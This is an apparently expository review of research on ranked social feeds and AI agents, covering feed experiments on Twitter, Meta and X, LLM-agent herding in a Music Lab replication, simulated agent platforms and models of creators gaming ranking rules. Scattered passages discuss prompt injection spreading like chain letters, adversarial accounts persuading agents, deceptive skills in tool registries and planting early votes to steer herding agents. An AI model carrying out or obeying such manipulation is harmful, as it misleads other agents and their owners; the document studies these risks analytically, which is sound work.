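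Milli and colleagues used the same ratings to build a third feed for each person. A tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want to see more. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed, with ties broken at random. This feed contained more happiness than the engagement feed and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility.

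The new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side. Readers' views of the two sides did not differ significantly between the new feed and the engagement feed. Such a feed could make political discussion more pleasant for each reader, with the side effect of showing them less disagreement.

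The survey answers seem fairly candid, rather than respectable answers that participants' clicks would contradict. Participants rejected attacks on their opponents less readily than attacks on themselves. If they had mainly wanted to look respectable, they would presumably have rejected both equally.

The side effect may be avoidable. Tweets could receive only three possible scores, so many tied, and the researchers tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility toward the other side. That greatly reduced hostile content without increasing readers' exposure to their own side. But both versions could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. Civil posts by opponents may have been scarce in that pool, and a platform with thousands of candidate tweets could get a different result.

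### Switching the algorithm off at Meta

In a 2020 election experiment, Guess and colleagues moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a feed of posts from friends and followed pages, newest first. According to the main results quoted in Reason's *Our News Feeds, Ourselves* (2023), these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw less uncivil content, which fits the Twitter audit. But they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, which complicates any conclusion from the audit that a newest-first feed is safer. As the previous section noted, the users' political attitudes hardly changed.

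Incivility and unreliability therefore moved in opposite directions. Ranking by predicted reactions can promote insults while other parts of the same system demote sources with a poor record, and a newest-first feed removes both effects. A newest-first feed also favors frequent posters, which may help some unreliable sources. The exposure claim can be true of one kind of harmful content and false of another on the same platform, so "harmful content" is too broad a category for it.

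The finding about untrustworthy sources is disputed because of Facebook's emergency changes around the election. According to *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Facebook designed these changes to slow the spread of false claims of voter fraud. If they made the algorithmic feed unusually clean during the experiment, comparing it with the newest-first feed would make Facebook's ordinary algorithm look better than it was. Przemyslaw Grabowicz, one of the critics, told University College Dublin, where he works, that the original paper gives the impression that the standard algorithm is good at stopping misinformation, "which is questionable". The criticism is serious for the Facebook result, but it does less to explain why the same thing happened on Instagram. It also doesn't affect the finding on uncivil content, where the newest-first feed did better.

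The critics also worry about the arrangement behind the research, because companies can learn in advance what researchers plan to measure but don't have to announce changes to their algorithms. Meta funded the original project and supplied 12 of its co-authors. According to Courthouse News, the critics accept that Meta had no right to approve the paper before publication. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) raises similar doubts about a newer study, in which 12 of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees and all the measurements came from Meta's systems. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, so results from 2020 may be a poor guide to its current feeds.

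### Switching it on at X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, ran the X experiment mentioned in the previous section without the platform's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could test the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

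Switching it off changed no political attitude the researchers measured, in line with the Meta result. Switching it on did. People who moved to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Volodymyr Zelensky positively. Their party loyalties didn't change, nor did their dislike of the other party. (Experimenters who deliberately reranked X feeds by partisan hostility did change that dislike, as the title of *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) indicates.)

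Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to whom people follow. The algorithm showed users posts by conservative activists, and some users followed them. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed off it. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts they found through it, so it can keep influencing their chronological feeds long afterward. This would explain why experiments that only turn the algorithm off find no effect.

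The explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from others in ways the survey did not measure, and only about 1,200 participants were in the group that tested switching on the algorithmic feed. The statistical evidence for the individual effects is moderately strong, and an index combining the policy and news questions gives a clearer result. The effects came mostly from Republicans and independents.

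In the browser data, from several hundred participants, a typical post had 933 likes in the algorithmic feed and 40 in the chronological feed. Posts by news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed but only 11% of the algorithmic feed, while the share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones. Showing fewer news posts and more activist posts gives readers more material written to persuade, though this is not adversarial content in itself, since activists can be honest and news outlets can mislead.

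### Replies and rage bait

In August 2026, 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reported on a paper about why X might show people things they dislike. The headline goes further than the paper. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) measured values, not rage, using a standard list of 19 that includes tradition, caring and personal security. A sample of 715 American X users answered a questionnaire that in effect ranked their own values, and a language model labelled the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed. The researchers then checked which of those posts the algorithm promoted.

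The study compared rankings using a correlation that runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). Posts from followed accounts matched users' own values moderately well (0.30), but the values that the algorithm promoted correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15). The algorithm tended to raise posts about tradition, conformity and security, and lower posts about caring and concern for others. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

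Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies lead the feed to show people posts they disagree with. Users tended to like and repost things that matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but the correlation for replies was close to zero (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Under Twitter's 2023 weights, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. Someone who argues with posts they disagree with could therefore cause the feed to show them more such posts, even if most of their activity is liking posts they agree with.

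The evidence for this loop is thin. Replies made up 6.8% of recorded reactions, and the study had only 961 labelled reactions, from 149 people. If the same share applies to the labelled reactions, about 65 of them were replies. The correlations for replies are also close to zero, which suggests more that people reply to all sorts of posts than that they seek out posts they oppose. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

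X may have run something like an experiment on how replies affect rage bait. After the paper appeared, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that angry replies had been causing people to see more rage bait, and that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor. According to 404 Media, Bier said that in July the company multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 for posts by friends, and that this cut rage bait by an "order of magnitude". Bier gave no data, and companies have reasons to announce that they have solved a problem. Still, this is an unusual admission from someone who had access to the system, and it supports the suspicion that ranking by predicted replies spreads rage bait better than the 65 replies do.

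### From human readers to AI readers

These findings apply most directly to agents that read human platforms. An agent that fetches ten posts from a feed ranked by people's reactions should get much the same sample that Milli and colleagues collected, with more anger and hostility than the ten newest posts would have. This is true regardless of how the agent would have reacted to the posts. If an agent with its own account follows accounts that the ranked feed recommends, its list of follows may still be skewed after its owner switches it to a newest-first feed.

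The effect of reply weights should also carry over to agents, since the formula on X doesn't depend on why an account replies. If an owner tells an agent to correct any factual errors it finds, the agent will reply mostly to posts that contain them. A formula that gives replies a high weight could then promote those posts to the agent, and perhaps to others, even without any outrage.

The human studies are a poor guide to what agents will upvote. The 12% effect of a moral-emotional word comes from people who, on the usual account, want to signal loyalty to their side or find such words hard to ignore. A language model has learned from text by such people and might imitate their taste, or its training might have made it wary of angry posts. GPT-4 agreed with human readers about which tweets were angry, but that doesn't show it would upvote them. Agents' votes also depend on their instructions,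 as the changes to Moltbook's checklist showed, and an owner can quickly rewrite those.

The gap between what people click and what they say they want may not have a close equivalent among agents either. Surveys are scarce on human platforms because people tire of answering them, whereas an agent can easily rate every post it reads. But the same model produces both the rating and the vote from the same text, so a post that manipulates one could manipulate the other. An agent could, however, recommend an article it has never opened, as people do, because it always has the post in its context but not necessarily the linked article.

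The human data provide no basis for extrapolating to prompt injection. The nearest human equivalent is probably the chain letter, which contains instructions to copy it and pass it on, and none of these studies covered chain letters.

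## How AI agents respond to popularity counts and ranked feeds

Studies of people give little guidance on what AI agents will upvote, but researchers can test agents directly by running the same population many times and changing only what the agents see. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) did this with 168,480 agents running on 13 language models. The agents recommended songs, and some could see how often earlier agents had recommended each one. Seeing the counts changed the collective result for every model, in most cases far more than it does for people.

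### The Music Lab, with people and with agents

The design comes from the Music Lab, a study that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers split participants among separate copies of the site, called worlds. In one world, participants saw nothing about other people's choices, while in eight others they saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. The songs appeared in a random grid in one experiment and in a list with the most downloaded at the top in another.

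Visible counts made the hits bigger and harder to predict, and both effects were stronger with the sorted list. But good songs that had fallen behind tended to recover, and a 2022 reanalysis by Arnout van de Rijt found that popularity moved closer to the songs' own appeal as downloads accumulated.

Hashemi and colleagues replaced the participants with agents, each with a persona that specified an age, gender, country and two favourite genres. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could have come across them in training, and gave the agents only titles and lyrics. Each agent first saw all 48 titles and picked exactly four. It then read the lyrics of those four and answered yes or no to recommending each. Every yes raised that song's count by one before the next agent's turn. The researchers set up 17 worlds for each model:

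| Condition | Counts | Order of titles | Worlds | Agents per world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | hidden | random | 1 | 1,440 |
| Weak influence | shown | random | 8 | 720 |
| Strong influence | shown | highest count first | 8 | 720 |

### Divergence and unpredictability

A song's market share is the fraction of all recommendations in its world that it receives. Shares in the independent world show how much a model favours each song when it knows nothing about other agents' choices. To measure how far an influence world departed from them, Hashemi and colleagues used a standard quantity called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

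divergence = sum over all songs of p × log(p / q)

Here p is a song's share in the influence world and q is its share in the independent world. The divergence is zero if the shares are identical. If there are only two songs and independent agents split evenly between them, a 60–40 split in an influence world gives a divergence of 0.02. An 80–20 split is three times as far from even, and its divergence is 0.19, almost ten times as large.

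Unpredictability measures how much a song's share differed between the eight influence worlds. The researchers averaged this difference over all pairs of worlds and all songs. Unpredictability would be low if the same songs won in every world, even if the counts had pushed every world far from independent judgement.

Mean divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Because divergence grows faster than the shift in market shares, the agents' shares moved perhaps three times as far as people's under weak influence and twice as far under strong influence. The gap is narrower under strong influence, where songs were sorted, partly because people respond strongly to sorting. In the original data, people favoured songs near the top of a list even when its order was random, whereas most of the models chose about equally from all 48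 positions.

Displaying a popularity count beside each title had a large effect on the agents even without ranking. In the weak-influence condition, which showed the counts but randomized the order, every model's choices diverged significantly from those it made independently. Sorting by popularity increased the divergence in 12 of the 13 models (the exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6) and raised the mean divergence by 65%. Agents could therefore still herd on a newest-first feed that displays vote counts, or in a registry that lists skills by latest update but shows download counts.

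Unpredictability in the sorted worlds averaged 0.0239 across the models. With 48 songs, this means about 57% of the recommendations in one world would have to go to different songs to match another world's results. The figure was about 7% between two random halves of the independent world. So the models had stable tastes when they chose independently, but the same model produced very different charts from the same songs once its agents could see each other's choices.

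### Which models resisted

The most resistant models were mostly reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. In the sorted worlds, GPT-5 came close to the human level of divergence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, was at more than eight times that level.

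The table gives results for some of the models under strong influence. The capability score is an index that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. The other two columns show how songs' market shares correlate between the influence worlds and the independent world, and between the first 30 agents in each influence world and all later agents.

| Population | Capability score | Match with independent choices | Match between first 30 and later choices |
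|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | – | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 nano | 19 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

In the Gemma worlds, the first 30 agents (4% of the population) in effect decided the result, and the model's own taste in songs hardly mattered. For GPT-5, the early agents' choices predicted the result only slightly better than independent taste did.

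Across the 13 models, more capable models tended to diverge less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and a borderline −0.55 under weak influence. Hashemi and colleagues expect susceptibility on simple tasks like this one to decline as models improve. That seems likely, and even the most capable models they tested were no longer the newest by October 2026. But the link is only a correlation among 13 models, and capability overlaps with reasoning, size and training method. Many agents also run on small, cheap models, so improvements in the most capable models don't protect every population of agents.

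Whether the best models herd more than people depends on the measure. In the sorted worlds, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 were all slightly less unpredictable than people, and their choices matched their independent tastes better than people's did. One reason may be that agents running on the same model agree with each other before they see any counts. In the independent worlds, the models' recommendations were much more concentrated on a few songs than people's were, and a few shared favourites can keep a correlation high.

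### Cascades that don't correct themselves

The researchers also tested whether the effects of a bad start faded over time. They split the choices in each influence world into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the independent ranking. In the human data, the later half agreed better in 15 of 16 worlds. The correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among agents, the changes went in both directions and averaged about zero in the sorted worlds.

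This is weaker evidence against the capable models than against the others, because a population that already follows its independent taste closely has less room to improve. The worlds were also fairly short, and correction might have come after several thousand more agents. Still, the worlds did not consistently recover over 720 agents, and on an agent platform, that many agents can read a post within minutes.

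A more general weakness of the comparison with people is that the tasks differed. People listened to music, downloaded songs and chose how many to try, whereas agents read lyrics, recommended songs and always tried four. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a rough benchmark and say that a matched experiment with people is still needed. Comparisons between models don't have this problem. When agents could open 12 songs instead of four, mean divergence in the sorted worlds fell from 1.19 to 0.75, so agents that inspect more options herd less, though they still herd a lot.

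### When following others makes sense

Following a popularity count can be sensible. In the standard economic account of cascades, from 1992, each person has some private evidence and can see what others chose. Suppose each reader's own judgement of a calendar tool is right two times out of three, and the first two readers both recommend it. A third reader who thinks the tool is bad is outnumbered two to one and can sensibly go along with them, as can later readers. The count keeps rising, but recommendations after the second add no new information about the tool.

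Even the first two recommendations may contain little information when they come from AI agents, because two copies of one model may make the same mistake. Each population in the song experiment used a single model, so the results apply best to groups of agents that share a model. Hashemi and colleagues did not test mixed populations, which might herd less because their early choices would vary more.

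It may be hard to train or instruct agents to ignore the crowd only when it is wrong. Hashemi and colleagues cite a study of 23 models by Hussain and Nielbo, in which methods that made models resist incorrect peers generally also made them less willing to accept correct ones. Reasoning made models better at both resisting incorrect peers and accepting correct ones on questions they could work out for themselves, but it did not remove the trade-off on harder questions or questions of fact. An agent deciding whether to believe a stranger's claim about a software flaw often faces such a question.

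Herding also complicates the selection model described earlier, in which manipulative posts gain share because readers react to them 1.3 times as often. If early luck decides which items become popular, this advantage may make little difference to any one item. Strong herding could therefore weaken selection for manipulative content whose only advantage is that agents like it. But it would help anyone who can control the first few votes. Hashemi and colleagues did not plant false counts, so their experiment doesn't show how many votes an attacker would need.

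### Feed length and instructions

The song experiment always used a list of 48 titles and barely changed the instructions. In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) varied both the number of posts shown and the instructions, using an imitation of the Chinese platform Weibo built on the OASIS simulator. They gave 558 agents profiles and follower links based on real users, and started the discussion with 50 real posts about the AI company DeepSeek. All the agents ran on the same small model, with about 8 billion parameters. At each activation, an agent saw about 7, 10, 18 or 33 posts with their like and reshare counts, and could then read, like, repost or quote them.

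Agents were much more likely to react to posts that others had already reacted to. With the shortest feed and neutral instructions, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of a post's earlier reactions multiplied the odds of another reaction by about 100. That figure overstates herding because Peng and colleagues let the counts develop naturally instead of assigning them at random. A post that appeals to one agent will probably appeal to another copy of the same model, even if the counts are hidden. The song experiment avoids this problem by measuring appeal separately.

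The experimenters assigned feed length, so its effect is easier to interpret. When agents had neutral instructions and posts had no earlier reactions, the odds that an agent would react to a given post were about a quarter as high in the longest feed as in the shortest. Longer feeds also made agents somewhat less responsive to popularity.

The instructions could reverse that result, as they did in one condition where the prompt described reposting as what most users do. Reposts rose from under 0.2% of all decisions to between 1.6% and 5.5%, and agents with long feeds relied on popularity much more than agents with short ones. Agents with the longest feeds were more likely than those with the shortest to react to posts that already had many reactions. One sentence about what other users usually do can therefore change how a population of agents responds to the same feed. This fits what happened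 with Moltbook's checklist, where explicit steps changed agents' behaviour at once.

The study does not show how ranking affects the results, since the recommendation rule was the same in every condition. It also tested only one topic and one model, and models of that size did badly in the song experiment.

### How many others does an agent need to see?

Another way to measure social influence is to find an agent's threshold, the share of others who must do something before the agent does it too. A person who switches to a messaging app once half of their friends use it has a threshold of 50%.

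*Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* ("How AI agents can influence the spread of ideas on social networks"), a November 2026 report in the Russian newspaper Век, described a study of how many others must adopt an idea or product before people and five language models do the same. Mingmin Feng, Eric Hitz and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Corvinus University of Budapest published the study in npj Complexity on 6 November. They took two earlier experiments with people, one about support for energy policies (277 participants) and one about switching to a messaging app (284 participants), and gave the models similar tasks. The tasks stated how many other people supported a policy or how many acquaintances already used the app. The models generally needed fewer supporters or users than people did before they backed the policy or switched to the app.

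Feng and colleagues then used these thresholds to simulate adoption in 18 real friendship networks among American teenagers, running the simulation 155,520 times with different proportions of AI agents. More agents led to wider adoption, and even a fairly small share of them could increase it. An agent with a low threshold adopts early, which gives its human neighbours one more example and may push some of them past their own thresholds.

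The measured thresholds are evidence that the song results aren't limited to songs. The spread is a calculation, because no agents took part in a real community, and the networks had no feed or ranking rule. Low thresholds could matter more on a ranked platform, where each early reaction also brings a post more readers. *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports a related finding from another experiment, in which models choosing on someone's behalf overreacted to minor cues in how their options were presented.

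### Agents that vote on each other's posts

In the studies so far, agents mostly reacted to existing material. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) had agents write, vote and read in a loop. Each trial had 12 agents with different personas, who began evenly divided over a question of platform policy, such as whether sites should label AI-written content. In each of six rounds, every agent wrote a short post, stated its position on a scale from −3 to 3, and voted on up to five posts by others.

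The researchers fixed their analysis plan in advance and ran 448 trials across seven small open-weight models, four topics and four conditions. In the control condition, agents saw only the topic. In the ranked-feed condition, they saw five posts from the previous round, most liked first. The other two conditions added adversarial accounts that argued for one side.

Agents with a ranked feed wrote slightly more alike. Usman and Williamson measured this with a score that compares the words in two posts and gives more weight to unusual ones. The score runs from 0 for no words in common to 1 for the same words in the same proportions. The ranked feed raised the score by 0.008 in four smaller models and 0.011 in three larger ones. The increase is statistically reliable but small, and similar wording doesn't mean similar opinions.

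The experiment doesn't show that ranking caused the increase, because the control group saw no posts at all. Agents' vocabulary could converge simply because they read each other's posts, in any order. Usman and Williamson say that the next study should add a comparison group that sees five randomly chosen posts.

With the ranked feed alone, the share of agents on the side under attack that held their positions fell by 3.9 percentage points in the smaller models. One model, Qwen 3.5 4B, accounted for about four-fifths of that drop. The larger models showed no clear change. Testing only Qwen 3.5 4B would have suggested that ranked feeds suppress minority opinion, even though Gemma 4 E4B showed no effect.

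The two adversarial conditions tested whether several accounts persuade better than one when they reach the same number of readers. In one condition, a single account wrote one post per round. In the other, four accounts made the same argument in their own words. Each honest agent saw one adversarial post in each of five rounds in both conditions, for 60 viewings per trial. Four accounts had no reliable advantage over one. They moved opinions 0.06 points more in the smaller models and 0.04 points less in the larger ones, and both estimates were compatible with zero.

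If this result holds up, a network of fake accounts is dangerous mainly because it can get more agents to read its message, for instance by upvoting its own posts. The threshold results suggest that an agent might also take a claim more seriously when four accounts make it in the same feed, but this experiment did not test that, because no agent saw two adversarial posts together.

### Simulated platforms

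Some researchers simulate whole platforms, with followers and reposts, to test how changes to the feed affect the network. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, created 500 agents with personas based on an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen agent could write a post about a news headline, repost something or follow another user. All the agents in the main runs used GPT-4o-mini.

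The agents quickly formed partisan groups, and about 92% of follower links between partisans connected members of the same party. 10% of posts received 90% of reposts. Agents with more partisan profiles gained slightly more followers and reposts, but the correlations were only about 0.1, which means that partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such problems can arise without recommendation algorithms, because reposting exposes users to new accounts and builds the follower network. Their standard feed doesn't quite support this, because it already included engagement ranking. Half of each ten-post feed came from accounts the agent followed, and the other half came from strangers, whose posts were more likely to appear if they had more reposts. A version that showed the strangers' posts newest first supports the conclusion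 better, because the link between partisanship and attention grew stronger there.

The newest-first version also made attention much more equal. The most-followed agent had 56 followers on average, compared with 203 in the standard version. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts stand out more when no algorithm filters the feed. A simpler possible explanation is that when popularity attracts more followers, luck gives a few agents enormous followings, and this random variation hides other effects. Removing the feedback would then raise the correlation between extremity and follower count even if extreme agents had gained nothing. So the result doesn't show that a newest-first feed gives extreme users more readers.

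The researchers also tested deliberately exaggerated versions of five other changes. Showing posts that already had many reposts less prominently spread attention more evenly, but did not affect partisanship. Showing more posts by political opponents had little effect, since agents kept reacting to their own side. Hiding biographies also had little effect. Favouring posts that an automatic classifier rated as reasoned and empathetic, a form of bridging-based ranking, weakened the advantage of partisan agents the most, but made attention more unequal.

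Hiding repost and follower counts hardly changed the network, which seems to conflict with the song experiment, where visible counts produced herding even without sorting. One likely reason is that the simulation's feed still ranked posts by reposts, so repost counts still influenced which posts the agents saw and kept attention unequal.

*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) compared two kinds of recommendation with none. One permanently linked users to new contacts, and the other showed individual posts to people outside the author's circle. Neither used votes. The recommended users either shared contacts with the author or were close in the network through people with similar opinions. In simulations with 100 agents, opinions were more spread out with recommendations. The measure of spread averaged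 0.64 without them and was 0.05 to 0.12 higher with them.

Part of the increase came from agents reading more posts. When the researchers stopped each simulation after the same number of viewings, the differences shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08, which is small compared with the variation between runs. Comparisons of ranking rules for agents also need to hold the number of viewings constant, because a rule that gets agents to read more will have larger effects of every kind.

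### How the simulator affects the result

A simulation can also give the wrong answer because of a setting that nobody thought important. Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* by asking whether agents act more when an algorithm chooses their feed than when posts appear newest first.

Agents could at first take up to 12 actions per round, a limit included because most simulators impose one. The choice of feed made no difference to how many actions they took, but they used nearly all 12 whichever feed they had, so the limit could have hidden a difference. With the limit raised to 20, agents took 16.9 actions per round with a recommendation algorithm modelled on Twitter's and 15.6 with the newest-first feed, a significant difference of about 8%.

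Responding 16 times to a feed of ten posts is unrealistic, so the researchers instructed the agents to behave more realistically. The strictest version, which asked agents to reason before acting, cut activity to about two actions per round. As the instructions became stricter, the difference between feeds narrowed or vanished, and agents switched from writing posts to liking and replying. With a somewhat larger model, agents were more active under the strictest instructions, and more of the difference between feeds remained.

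So the same simulator can support the conclusion that algorithmic feeds increase engagement or that they don't, depending on its settings. The setting with the clearest effect was also among the least realistic. Sarangi and colleagues present this as a demonstration of their method rather than a finding about social media. It is a good reason to distrust any simulation that reports only one configuration. In another case study, they reproduced an earlier result in which agents came to agree with their neighbours, then replaced GPT-4o-mini with Qwen3.5-4B. Opinions still changed, but neighbours no longer came to agree.

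The number of agents also matters. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports that interaction among models can magnify their individual biases, create new ones or even overturn their preferences, and that these effects change with group size in unexpected, nonlinear ways. Results from 12 agents may therefore not hold for 12,000, and it is hard to guess whether they would overstate or understate the effects in the larger group.

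These problems are most serious when agents stand in for people, though some such simulations do predict human results. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) tested ways to promote verified news, and one of them had effects in the same direction as in a comparable study of people. When the question is how AI agents behave, the agents are the subjects, so researchers don't have to show that they resemble humans. Experimenters still have to use the models, instructions and tools that agents have on actual platforms, and none of these experiments closely reproduced an OpenClaw agent with a memory, an owner and a checklist to run every half hour.

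### Do harmful items gain more?

The experiments provide good evidence that many AI agents follow visible popularity, but almost none on whether adversarial content becomes popular. All 48 songs were harmless. Peng and colleagues measured reactions to posts about a technology company, and Sarangi and colleagues counted actions of any kind. Larooij and Törnberg tracked how partisan the users were, not whether their posts misled anyone. Usman and Williamson did include adversarial posts, but fixed the number of viewings in advance, so votes could not change the posts' exposure.

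In a small test, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues showed agents a post in favour of remote work, either in a neutral version or with an extra sentence saying that anyone who disagreed wasn't paying attention. The extra sentence is mildly manipulative because it applies pressure without giving a reason. Among agents who disagreed with the post, 27% moved toward the author's view after reading the version with that sentence, compared with 53% after reading the neutral version.

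This result suggests that crude pressure can backfire on agents, but the test covered one sentence, one topic and 60 responses to each version. It also measured persuasion rather than votes or replies, and an agent that rejects a post may still reply to it.

Researchers could test this directly by adapting the song experiment to a tool registry. The catalogue would contain pairs of skills that do the same job, and one skill in each pair would carry false claims about its safety. In the independent world, where agents see no counts, their choices would test the engagement claim by showing whether they prefer the deceptive versions. The influence worlds would show whether counts and sorting strengthen that preference, weaken it or merely make it random which skills become popular. If agents reliably noticed the false claims when they read them, no ranking rule could do much to spread the deceptive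 skills.

Posts are harder to test than skills because agents rewrite what they read. In a preliminary study, Usman and Williamson tried to track a piece of misinformation by searching for its keywords, and found no matches even though agents had closely restated the claim. Matching by meaning found the restatements but could not distinguish agents who endorsed the claim from those who rebutted it. Two language models used as judges agreed on only 44% of the labels and disagreed about the direction of the experiment's result. Usman and Williamson therefore declined to rank the countermeasures they had tried.

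## How authors learn what ranking rewards

In the selection model, a kind of post gains share only if authors respond to exposure by making more of it. Authors can learn to do this by working out what the ranking rule rewards and planning for it, by repeating whatever earned them votes last time, or by copying what worked for someone else. A company can also train a language model on the posts an audience preferred.

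The evidence closest to real ranking comes from people on Twitter, where the likes and shares they received changed what they posted later. The best experiments on AI agents replace the ranked feed with something simpler, such as a choice between two posts or a shared record of teammates' work. None of these experiments changed a live platform's ranking rule to see what authors would write next.

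### Planning for the rule

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators as players in a game. Each creator decides how much quality and how much "gaming" to put into a post. Gaming covers tricks such as clickbait and offensive language, which raise engagement but make a post worse for the reader. In their simplest example:

engagement = quality + gaming

value to the reader = baseline + quality − gaming / tolerance

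cost to the creator = quality + k × gaming

Because k is at least 0 and less than 1, creators can raise engagement at lower cost by gaming than by improving quality. A reader refuses any post whose value is below zero. From the posts the reader would accept, the platform shows the one with the most engagement. That post's creator earns 1, and every creator pays the cost of their own post whether or not anyone sees it.

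Quality and gaming rise together because readers can leave. Suppose the baseline and the tolerance are both 1 and gaming takes no effort. A creator can add one unit of gaming, which reduces the reader's value from 1 to 0. Any further gaming would drive the reader away unless the creator adds an equal amount of quality. No creator will put in more effort than the prize of 1 is worth, so quality reaches at most 1 and gaming at most 2.

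Making gaming harder lowers quality in this model. If each unit of gaming uses 0.5 of a creator's budget of 1, the creator can reach a gaming level of 4/3, which uses 2/3 of the budget and leaves 1/3 for quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that the average quality readers consume falls in the same way when all readers have the same tolerance. They suggest that platforms publish their ranking rules, since creators who know the rule waste less effort learning how to game it. X took a step of this kind in August 2026 when it published its weights.

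But the extra quality doesn't make readers better off. When gaming takes no effort, creators use tricks until the reader gets nothing from the post. If the platform chose at random among acceptable posts, creators would have no reason to make an effort, and readers would keep their baseline value of 1. So engagement ranking leaves identical readers worse off than random selection whenever the baseline is above zero. When readers differ in tolerance, either rule can be better for them.

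Differences in readers' tolerance can also remove most of the incentive for quality. Each creator then targets readers with one level of tolerance and puts little effort into quality because there are few such readers to win. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with N levels of tolerance in which average quality is at most 1/N under engagement ranking, compared with 2/3 if the platform could rank by quality directly.

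Their check against real data is weak. They used the Twitter survey by Milli and colleagues, measuring gaming by a tweet's anger and quality by its number of likes. The two were positively correlated, but only at 0.13 in the engagement feed and 0.09 in the newest-first feed. Likes are also a poor measure of quality, since they are a form of engagement. If angry tweets attract more likes, the same correlation would appear without any creator investing in quality.

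The model assumes that readers recognise gaming and refuse posts with too much of it, which is its most important assumption for adversarial content. The assumption fits clickbait headlines that annoy people, but it fits convincing lies badly and doesn't fit hidden instructions to agents at all. A creator whose tricks go unnoticed doesn't need to make up for them with quality, so the model's more hopeful results probably don't extend to deception or prompt injection.

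### Crowding together or finding a niche

A ranking rule also influences which readers creators write for. In *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022), the platform compares embeddings of readers and posts, much as OASIS does, to calculate how well they match. The chance that it shows a reader post i is:

chance = exp(match of post i / T) / sum of exp(match / T) over all posts

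The temperature T controls how much the match matters. When T is near zero, each reader sees only the best match. When T is high, the platform spreads exposure more evenly, as it might if it explores by showing readers posts it is unsure about.

Hron and colleagues prove that a sufficiently high temperature leads all creators to make nearly the same thing. If there are n posts and the temperature is high, the formula is close to:

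chance ≈ 1/n + (match of post i − average match of all posts) / (n × T)

At a high temperature, the chance that a reader is shown a post rises linearly with how well the post matches that reader, so a creator's total exposure depends only on how well the post matches the average reader. If 60% of readers like gardening and 40% like chess, every creator does best with a post that leans toward gardening and includes a little chess. At a low temperature, a post that suits chess players slightly better than its rivals is shown to all of them, so some creators specialise in chess and choose their content to keep rivals out.

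More exploration by a recommender may make content less varied, though many people would expect the opposite. Hron and colleagues trained recommenders on film ratings from 943 people and music listening data from 13,698, then let simulated creators adjust their content step by step. With both datasets, the creators converged on similar content at the highest temperature, the setting with the most exploration.

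Some versions of the game have no stable outcome, because at least one creator can always gain by changing. The share of manipulative posts on such a platform might rise and fall indefinitely. The model has no term for harm, but it suggests that a rule that rewards close matches steeply would make it worthwhile to write for a small group unusually receptive to manipulation, whereas a flatter rule would favour broad appeal.

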